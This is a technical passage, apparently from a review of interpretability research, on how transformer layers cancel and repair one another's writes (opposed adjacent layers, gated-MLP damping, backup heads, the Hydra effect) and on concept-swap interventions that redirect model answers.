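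Janiak and colleagues measured this cancellation on 30 text samples, using the margin between the model's top two tokens. The more L0H2 seemed to push the margin towards one token, the more the erasing heads pushed it towards the other, with a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

They also looked for prompts where direct logit attribution would mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top", and the method attributes part of that lead to L0H2. The researchers then gave L0H2 unrelated text 300 times, and its attributed contribution hardly changed, while those of four other highly ranked heads changed drastically under the same test. L0H2's write favours "bottom" on almost any text, so its score doesn't show whether the head used the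 words of the prompt.

The researchers chose tokens for these prompts that line up with L0H2's write, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often. They also come from one head in one small model. But the underlying problem is general. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that when later heads cancel part of a write, the write's direct score can have the opposite sign to its true effect.

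The method can also understate a component's effect. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in models' mathematics, found that late attention heads in Gemma contributed nothing directly to the lead of the sign the model wrote. Removing them still changed that lead, because they act through later MLPs.

### Opposed writes in larger models

In GELU-4L, certain heads erase the output of one particular head. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report a weaker effect across whole networks. They measured the cosine between the total writes (attention plus MLP) of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens. A cosine of 1 means that two writes point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

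In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the writes of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, and neither did adjacent layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

Chance doesn't explain a value this low. Cosines between random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, typically differ from zero by only 0.016. Real writes occupy fewer directions, so a fairer comparison pairs one layer's write with the next layer's write at a different token. Those cosines averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The effect is still modest compared with GELU-4L. If two writes are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first.

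Models learn this opposition between neighbouring layers during training. Untrained models don't show it, and OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5 per cent of training, but it had begun to appear by 21 per cent. Most of the opposition comes from MLPs, which write against both the attention and the MLP of the previous layer, whereas attention blocks tend to write in similar directions to one another.

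Two layers could oppose each other without interacting, for instance if both respond to something earlier. Patrawala and colleagues therefore scaled one layer's write in the next layer's input from zero to twice its original size. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the write. In some layers, the cosine turned positive when they removed the write, so the next layer supplied some of what was missing, which resembles self-repair.

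### The case for "propose and reject"

Patrawala and colleagues then asked whether the next layer shrinks the whole write or picks out parts of it. Like the J-lens, their method uses a Jacobian, but for a single layer at a single token. They averaged this matrix with its transpose and broke the result into directions, each with a number $\lambda$ called an eigenvalue. If a change of size 1 along such a direction enters the layer, the amount along it that comes out is

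$$1 + \lambda$$

The layer erases the change at $\lambda = -1$, has no effect on it at $\lambda = 0$, and increases it by 50% at $\lambda = 0.5$.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. For each case, the researchers picked the fifty directions that held most of the previous layer's write. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and +0.5 in fifty cases where the two layers clearly opposed each other, but around zero in fifty cases without opposition. The next layer thus seemed to delete some parts of the write and reinforce others.

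They propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. At "202" in the number "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million". The next layer, which can attend to the rest of the number, would then cancel "hundred" and "thousand".

The opposition comes almost immediately, which supports this account, because erasure that only freed up space could happen at any later layer, after many components had used the write. Opposition is also more common where meaning depends on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline had on average 12.4 pairs of clearly opposed layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability", and every 1,000 tokens of preceding text added about one more pair. If the account is right, a word that leads in a middle layer could be a proposal that the next layer is about to reject, and opposed writes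 would show where the rejection happens. Patrawala and colleagues say that they did not test the hypothesis directly.

### Splitting the next layer's write

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, accept that adjacent layers cancel but dispute what the cancellation means. They repeated the measurement on the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B with the original code. The cosine averaged −0.12 over the layers where the effect is supposed to be strongest, and only the most opposed pair reached −0.21.

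They then split the next layer's write into parts. With $v$ for the previous layer's write, $\hat v$ for the same vector scaled to length 1, and $c_j$ for the next layer's write,

$$\frac{\hat v \cdot c_j}{\lVert v \rVert} = A + C - D$$

The left side is the projection ratio from the GELU-4L study. $A$ is what the next attention block writes along $v$. Dam and Gopalakrishnan separated $C$ from $D$ by rerunning the next MLP with $v$ subtracted from its input. $C$, the co-writing, is what the MLP writes along $v$ when $v$ is absent. $D$, the damping, is how much less it writes along $v$ when $v$ is present.

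| Model | Attention $A$ | Co-writing $C$ | Damping $D$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.34 | −0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 | +0.18 |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.09 |

Adjacent layers cancel when damping exceeds the other two parts combined. GPT-2's MLPs also damp the previous layer's write, but GPT-2 adds more in that write's direction in other ways, so the total is positive. Damping also changes the most during training. In OLMo-1B, it grew from almost nothing at 2 billion training tokens to 0.30 at 3 trillion, while co-writing stayed between 0.12 and 0.18.

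The figures in the table leave out each text's first token, five unusually large dimensions and each layer's average write. These exclusions change the results for some models. In Phi-3-mini, which Patrawala and colleagues list as an exception, they change the cosine from +0.08 to −0.05.

### How a closed gate subtracts what it reads

Most recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads the residual stream twice. With $z$ for the normalised stream, a neuron writes

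$$\phi(g \cdot z)\,(u \cdot z)\,d$$

The first reading, $g \cdot z$, controls a gate. The second, $u \cdot z$, supplies the content, and $d$ is the neuron's output vector. The function $\phi$ is usually SiLU or the similar GELU:

$$\text{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

A gate counts as closed when its input is negative, but SiLU and GELU still return small negative values there, as low as −0.28 for SiLU and −0.17 for GELU.

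A neuron with $d = u$ writes in the same direction it reads. If it reads 3 units of that direction and the gate's input is 2, SiLU returns 1.76 and the neuron adds 5.3 units. If the gate's input is −1, SiLU returns −0.27 and the neuron subtracts 0.8 units. With the same gate input and a reading of −3, it would add 0.8 units. In both cases with a negative gate input, the neuron pushes the reading towards zero. ReLU, an older function, returns exactly zero for negative inputs, so with ReLU the neuron would do nothing in these two cases.

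*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* describes this reversal for single neurons. It finds that "enrichment neurons", which write along the direction they read, dominate the early and middle layers of all 12 models it examines. Dam and Gopalakrishnan added up the effect over all neurons in ten gated models. In the layers they studied, 62 to 83 per cent of gates were closed at any given token, and 53 to 91 per cent of neurons wrote at least partly along the direction they read. Most neurons whose weights suggest they strengthen a direction therefore weaken it slightly at most tokens.

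Neurons of this kind whose gates were closed accounted for 71 to 140 per cent of the damping of the previous layer's write. The share can exceed 100 per cent because neurons with open gates partly offset the damping. The resulting contraction affects almost everything the MLP reads. A random direction shrinks by 15 to 46 per cent on average, depending on the model, but individual directions vary widely and 22 to 38 per cent of them grow.

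### Does the next layer single out the previous write?

If a layer evaluated the previous layer's write, it should cancel more of that write than of unrelated ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by nudging the MLP's input in different directions and measuring how much of each nudge the MLP removed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the MLP removed 26 per cent along the previous layer's write at the same token, 29 per cent along that layer's write at a different token, and 26 per cent along a random direction.

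All ten gated models likewise damped another token's write at least slightly more than the token's own. No layer had made that other write at that position, so later layers can't have been rejecting it, and most of the damping must have another cause.

They also reran the Jacobian analysis on the original model and text, with two added comparisons:

| Fifty strongest directions of | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 |
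|---|---|---|
| The token's own previous write | 37% | 29% |
| The same layer's write at another token | 41% | 16% |
| A random direction | 18% | 8% |

The cluster near −1, which had looked like rejection, is just as large for another token's write. Dam and Gopalakrishnan conclude that both clusters are typical of any layer's writes. The second column fits that conclusion less well, because reinforced directions are almost twice as common for the token's own write as for another token's. The next layer may therefore selectively strengthen, rather than reject, part of what the previous layer wrote at that token.

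This also weakens the argument from timing. An MLP two layers after a write still damps it about 90 to 95 per cent as strongly as the MLP one layer after. But by then the layer in between has usually removed some of the write, and attention adds more in the same direction. Cancellation can therefore be concentrated in adjacent layers even if no MLP specifically cancels the output of the layer just before it. It is still unexplained why newlines and numbers show more cancellation than ordinary words.

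### Training the cancellation away

If closed gates cause the cancellation, removing their negative output should stop it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a further 249 million tokens while gradually reducing that output to zero. A control version had the same training with its gates unchanged.

The adjusted cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021 in the altered model but was still −0.170 in the control. Damping of the previous write fell from 0.336 to about zero. Three repeats with the training data in different orders gave almost identical results. Llama-3.2-1B was trained only once in each version, and its cosine rose from −0.222 to +0.148 in the altered version, compared with −0.181 in the control.

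The altered models still worked but predicted text less well, with a loss 0.165 nats higher than the control's in Qwen and 0.341 nats higher in Llama. This doesn't show that cancellation itself is useful, because both models had learned to rely on one activation function and then had to adapt to another. Qwen's loss was still falling relative to the control's when training ended. Small models trained from scratch without the negative output did about as well as those trained with it, but none of these small models developed cancellation, so they can't show what it contributes.

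The experiment is strong evidence that closed gates cause the cancellation in these two models. It doesn't rule out that models also reject particular features, because all the comparisons use whole writes or random directions. Dam and Gopalakrishnan note that testing single features would require a dictionary of them. The models they studied had at most 8 billion parameters.

The erasure in GELU-4L differs from the contraction in the gated models. Six attention heads cause it by reading L0H2's write and removing about 90 per cent of it, far more than the average contraction in any of those models. But L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" on unrelated text too, so there is little reason to think that the six heads are suppressing a prediction of the next word.

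### Why opposed writes need not lower a token

Even where one layer clearly writes against another, the token that the first layer promoted can gain from both. Suppose the previous write is $(1, 4)$ and the next is $(2, -1)$, where the first number is the contribution to the margin of "Texas" over "Austin" and the second is something unrelated to either word. The cosine between the two writes is

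$$\frac{1 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx -0.22$$

This is close to the reported average, even though both layers raise "Texas", the first by 1 and the second by another 2. The layers oppose each other only in the other number.

More generally, the next layer's write splits into a part along the previous write $v$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it. With $\beta$ for the projection ratio and $w$ for the direction that separates two tokens, its contribution to their margin is

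$$w \cdot c_j = \beta\,(w \cdot v) + w \cdot r$$

With $\beta = -0.14$, as in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first term removes 14 per cent of what the previous layer added to the margin. It removes the same share for every pair of tokens, so by itself it can't reverse the order given by the previous layer's write. It could still change which token leads when total scores are close, because it doesn't reduce the scores from earlier layers. The second term depends on the remainder, which can raise or lower any token and, at a cosine of −0.2, has 98 per cent of the write's length.

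The same caution applies to comparing a layer's write with the whole residual stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the cosine similarity between the two in Llama 3.1 70B was mostly negative in the first half, excluding the earliest layers, and positive in the second half. They interpret this as a shift from erasing features to strengthening them. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) adopts this interpretation and uses the layer where the sign changes to measure how much of its depth a model uses.

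Csordás and colleagues warn that if a layer erases one feature while writing another, the new feature won't show up in the cosine. Closed gates could also make the cosine negative in the first half of the network, because aligned neurons are most common there. Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not test this.

Cosines are unreliable even between single features. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream and one MLP's write in Pythia-160M into features. They removed one feature at a time from the MLP's write and recorded which features of the resulting stream changed strongly. They found 38,125 combinations of a stream feature and an MLP feature with a strong effect on a third feature. In 88 per cent of them, neither the stream feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine of at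 least 0.7 with the third. In a partial test on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 54 per cent.

Showing that a layer suppressed "Texas" in particular would require measuring that token's own margin. The layer would have to lower "Texas" more than comparable words, and stop doing so when the earlier support for "Texas" is removed. McDougall and colleagues have evidence of this kind for copy suppression in GPT-2 Small, but the studies of adjacent layers did not include such a test for any token.

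## What later layers do when an earlier part is removed

When researchers remove an attention head that supports a token, the token's logit often falls by less than the head was adding to it, because later components change their outputs and partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. It is good evidence that later components' outputs depend on what earlier layers leave in the residual stream, since those outputs would otherwise stay the same when the head is removed.

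### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the part of the change in a token's logit that the removed component's direct effect doesn't account for:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the observed change in the token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed component's direct effect. The same subtraction works for margins. In this invented example, a head adds 1.0 to the margin of the right answer:

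| Contribution to the margin | Intact model | Head removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| A later neuron that lowers the answer | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| A later head that was inactive | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Everything else | +2.6 | +2.6 | 0 |
| Final margin | +3.0 | +2.7 | −0.3 |

Based on the direct effect, the margin should fall by 1.0, but it falls by only 0.3, so self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. More than half of this comes from a neuron that subtracts less than before and the rest from a head that starts to contribute, which the total alone doesn't show.

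### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in sentences about Mary and John. When they removed all three name movers, the right name's margin fell by only 5 per cent. They then measured every head's direct effect again and selected the eight that now supported the right name most, which they called "backup name movers".

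In the intact model, four of the eight heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

Removing heads one at a time largely misses these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. This ranking separated the eight backups from the rest with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the same heads by how much each one's effect grew after the name movers were removed raised the score to 0.94.

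### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. In each run, they replaced one layer's attention or MLP output at the last position with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation). They then measured how much each later block contributed to the logit of the model's original top token.

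"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which removing an important attention layer caused one later attention layer to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper names this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

The late MLPs responded differently. In the intact model, many of them lowered the leading token's score, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted the token was missing. These MLPs therefore suppress whichever token is ahead, by an amount that depends on how strongly earlier layers support it.

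When an attention layer in the middle of the network was removed, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the removed contribution explained 92 per cent of the variance in the compensation. Almost all of that compensation came from MLPs, but later attention layers contributed more when the removed layer was earlier.

### Single heads on ordinary text

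Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads on samples of The Pile, a large, varied collection of training text. They tested several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, on up to a million tokens per model. For each head, they examined the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

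Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the effect of removing it.

Part of the repair came from a small number of neurons that had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the head was removed. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last layer restored at least 10 per cent of the removed head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases examined. The neurons involved changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

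### Repair by the final normalisation

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia models also showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP block comes after them. The only remaining cause is the final normalisation. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream, the normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. With $z$ for the token's original logit, and $\rho$ and $\rho'$ for the scale before and after the removal, the change is

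$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\rho}{\rho'} - 1\right) z + \frac{\rho}{\rho'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the scale shrinks so that $\rho/\rho'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no later component responded to the removal.

The scale usually shrinks because a head that supports the right token tends to write in the same direction as other components. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91 per cent of the selected tokens under resample ablation and on all of them when the researchers replaced the head's output with zeros.

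Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They consider this figure rough because the shares were so erratic that they had to limit each one to between 0 and 100 per cent.

Normalisation should repair a small margin over another token much less than it repairs a large logit. If the 15 in the example were a margin of 3, the first term would add only 0.06 and the margin would fall by 0.45.

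### Repair by copy suppression

Copy suppression also produces self-repair, because a head that lowers a predicted word lowers it less once the prediction weakens. McDougall and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Small by removing name movers and recording how much each later component's contribution to the margin changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total repair.

When the name movers promote "Mary", the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads subtract less and the backup heads copy more, and both changes favour "Mary". However, the part of the residual stream that directly promotes the name had little effect on self-repair, so these heads seem to respond mostly to something else that the name movers write.

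Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair exactly into its sources, using the same kind of sentence. If $D$ is the contribution that disappears with the removed heads, the drop in the margin is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Removing the ten heads that most supported the right name in GPT-2 XL led to a total repair of 0.97 logits. The reduction in copy suppression ($R$) contributed 0.32, the net change in all other heads and MLPs ($B$) contributed 0.51, and the effect of normalisation ($N$) contributed 0.14.

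### Larger models repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They removed heads until the lost contribution was about the same in each model, roughly 0.8 logits. To test which responses mattered, they also repeated the removal while holding selected later heads at their original outputs:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Drop in margin, all responses allowed | Drop with backup heads frozen | Drop with backup and suppression heads frozen |
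|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing the heads that supported the right name slightly increased its margin. In the three largest, more than half of the loss reached the output. Freezing the backup heads made the result worse at every size, so they still compensate in the largest models, but for less of the loss.

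Copy suppression explains much of the difference. It removes about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model, a quarter of the final margin, but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the smaller model can recover far more when suppression weakens. The researchers counted only two suppression heads in each model, so they could have missed suppression that larger models spread over more heads. Including it would change how much of the repair they attribute to each source, but not the total.

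These results also affect how to interpret logit-lens readings from the middle layers. In the four smaller models, the lens showed the right name's margin rising above its final value and then falling. In the two largest, the margin was highest at the output. The researchers suggest that smaller models first promote the name too strongly and that later layers suppress the excess. In four models that they followed through training, the excess and the suppression broadly developed together, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't establish it. The size of the excess also depends on how the lens normalises each layer.

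If they are right, a token with a strong lead in the middle of a small model will finish with a smaller one. The same correction would also produce self-repair, because later heads suppress the name less when earlier heads promote it less.

### Deleting, swapping and skipping whole layers

Models can still work after a whole layer is removed, not just a few heads. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, letting the residual stream pass through unchanged, and in other runs swapped neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of The Pile, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy, and deeper models were more robust.

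The first layer was an exception, because removing or moving it made the models spread their probability over many tokens and predict very poorly. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so neighbouring layers often don't depend on running in a strict order.

This robustness could also arise without self-repair. Lad and colleagues suggest that many short paths through the network each contribute to the prediction, so losing one rarely changes the top token. In that case, later layers would not need to change what they write. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring what the later layers write after the deletion.

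Csordás and colleagues made that measurement in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and compared each later layer's write with its write in the intact model:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

Here $c_l$ is what layer $l$ writes in the intact model, and $\bar{c}_l$ is what it writes after the skip. They took the largest value over all positions and problems so that even an occasional dependence would show up.

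Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed what later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect on later layers, although second-half layers mattered about as much for the model's prediction. When the researchers skipped second-half layers only at earlier positions, the computation at later positions barely changed, except for a few layers near the top. So most late layers seem to adjust the current prediction fairly independently, rather than prepare results for later layers to use.

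A similar pattern appears in models trained on protein sequences. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that skipping many late layers had little effect on later computation, although in one model, ESM3, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly the earliest ones.

Weak dependence between late layers is compatible with self-repair by late heads, because the relative change is measured over a layer's whole write. If 10 per cent of a write changes and most of that change lies along one token's direction, it can restore much of that token's logit while the relative change stays small.

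### What removing a component can't show

A component can contribute to the answer even if removing it has little effect on the output. In Pythia-410M, the removed heads added 0.8 logits to the right name's margin, yet the margin rose without them. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that these heads were useless or slightly harmful.

McGrath and colleagues point out that removing a component can have no effect for two opposite reasons. Later layers may have been cancelling the component's write completely, so that it never helped the token at the output. Or the write may have reached the output in full and helped the token, and another component replaced it after the removal.

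Removal also puts the model into states that no text would produce, which alone may explain some results. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M with zeros, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been supporting it. There was no later block to respond, so the rise came entirely from the change in the normalisation scale. They recommend either not replacing outputs with zeros or holding that scale fixed.

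Setting an activation to zero may not even remove the information it carries. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge statements true or false, and compared each statement with a version that reverses the answer. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the original and $a'$ on the reversed version, they describe any replacement value $v$ as a dose:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

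The normal activation gives a dose of 1, the activation from the reversed version gives −1, and the midpoint between them gives 0. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false version. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, which signals "false" three times as strongly as the false version does. For the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +3, which triples the correct signal. Only the midpoint value of 3 would remove the difference between them.

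Repair occurs in less extreme states too. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues also rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads kept running but contributed 1.70 logits less, while the margin fell by only 0.54.

Removal is still useful despite these problems. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom hides the most important ones. It is more likely to cause errors for moderately important components.

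### A learned function or a by-product?

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop backups. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout can't be the only cause, though it may contribute. Lad and colleagues found GPT-2, which was trained with dropout, more robust to layer deletion than Pythia, but GPT-2 layers also have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

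In another version of the idea, McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component and so favours networks that can work without it. Components don't break this way when a finished model runs, so the ability to work without them would otherwise seem to waste parameters.

Alternatively, repair may be a by-product of mechanisms that serve other purposes and don't need to detect that a component is missing. This is clearly true of normalisation, which rescales every vector whether or not anything has been removed. It is also the simplest explanation of copy suppression, which already improves the intact model's predictions on ordinary text.

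Ahmad and colleagues argue that the same holds for self-repair in general. They varied the dose to the one or two neurons that carry more than half of the true-or-false signal in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At each dose, they measured how much a later unit, such as a neuron, supported the right verdict. Between doses of −1 and 1, the support roughly followed a straight line:

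$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant $c$ is the unit's support at a dose of zero. A negative slope $\gamma$ means the unit supports the verdict more as the main neurons' signal weakens. Of the 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted fairly well the results at two intermediate doses. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads tested on Wang's task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

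A straight line is good evidence against a mechanism that switches on only after serious damage. It doesn't show that every such unit was opposing the answer beforehand, though Ahmad and colleagues claim this. A unit with $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ has a negative slope, but it contributes nothing at the normal dose and 0.5 when the signal is gone, so it acts as a backup without opposing the answer in the intact model. Some of their units did oppose the answer in the intact model, including one neuron each in Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, so both kinds may occur.

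Backup heads are the hardest case for the by-product view. Rushing and Nanda propose that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, the signal never appears and a later head does the job instead. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text even when nothing has been removed. The backups also copied names when they were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

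This account doesn't assume the model was trained to cope with damage, but it doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences do not seem to have backups. It is still unclear whether training favours backups for their own sake, because these experiments all study finished models or follow training without changing it.

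## Changing a middle-layer word to see whether the answer follows

To test what information later layers use, researchers can replace one middle-layer word with another, such as "Texas" with "California", and check whether the answer changes to match. This test is more specific than removing part of the model, which shows only whether later layers respond to the removal.

### How a swap works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues make such edits with the J-lens's word directions. To exchange a source word $s$ for a target word $t$ at some layer, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute how much of each the residual stream contains:

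$$c = V^{\dagger} h$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the two amounts, $c_s$ and $c_t$, for which $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ comes closest to $h$. Two separate projections would count any overlap between the directions twice. With $\sigma$ for the operation that exchanges the two amounts, the edited vector is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c) = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

If the vector contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes it to 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same, and the later layers then run as usual. The size of the edit depends on how much more of the source word than the target word the vector contained. If the vector contains little of either, the swap changes almost nothing.

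### Redirecting two-step answers

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time replacing the middle-layer word with a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the new word ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

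Swaps also changed output words that had not been swapped. In the couplet about the soldier, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" also changed the word before it, so the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". In a Chinese prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

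One objection is that the direction for "spider" may overlap with the direction for "8". The swap would then raise "6" directly, without the model working out anything from "ant". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate words or the answers, starting from different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only because the word's direction contained part of the answer's, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent.

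The results are less clear for Qwen3.6-27B, a model with public parameters. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, redirected 52 per cent of two-step answers in this model, a high share given that it answers only 63 per cent of the prompts correctly without an edit. But Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, reports that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. For pairs such as France and Paris, the model may combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction instead of taking two steps in order.

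Nanda's team also failed to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, possibly because of experimental errors or the weaker model, but did reproduce the swaps between languages. So in Qwen, the success rate has held up better than the timing evidence, and the overlap objection remains unresolved.

#### Which part of a concept matters

A model's representation of a concept contains more than the concept's word direction. To see which part affects the answer, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations from several prompts that imply the concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split this vector into a combination of 25 word directions and a remainder.

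The word directions accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping that part redirected 61 per cent of answers on 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected 28 per cent. That share fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's word coordinates at their original values, which stopped later layers from rebuilding the new word. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the word directions.

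#### Deleting a concept or replacing it

A swap both deletes one concept and adds another. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested the two operations separately, using concepts such as "black hole" that span several tokens. To get a direction for a concept, they had the model read its name followed by an unrelated sentence, and averaged the activations over that sentence. They ran 2,400 trials on each of five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The ranges below cover all five models:

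| Edit | New answer in the top ten | Original answer in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the concept | 28–61% | 4–32% |
| Only add the new concept | 20–58% | 8–49% |
| Only delete the old concept | 4–5% | 30–43% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 2–5% | 90–97% |

Deleting the concept usually pushed the original answer out of the top ten but almost never brought the new one in. Later layers therefore depended on the matching concept to produce each answer. Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter criterion, requiring first place rather than a change in the top ten, so the two studies' success rates are not comparable.

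### Words that are readable but unused

The same word can affect one task and not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the accompanying question or instruction.

When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered "French" instead of "Spanish". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and for the currency used before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, and the pattern was similar across eight passages.

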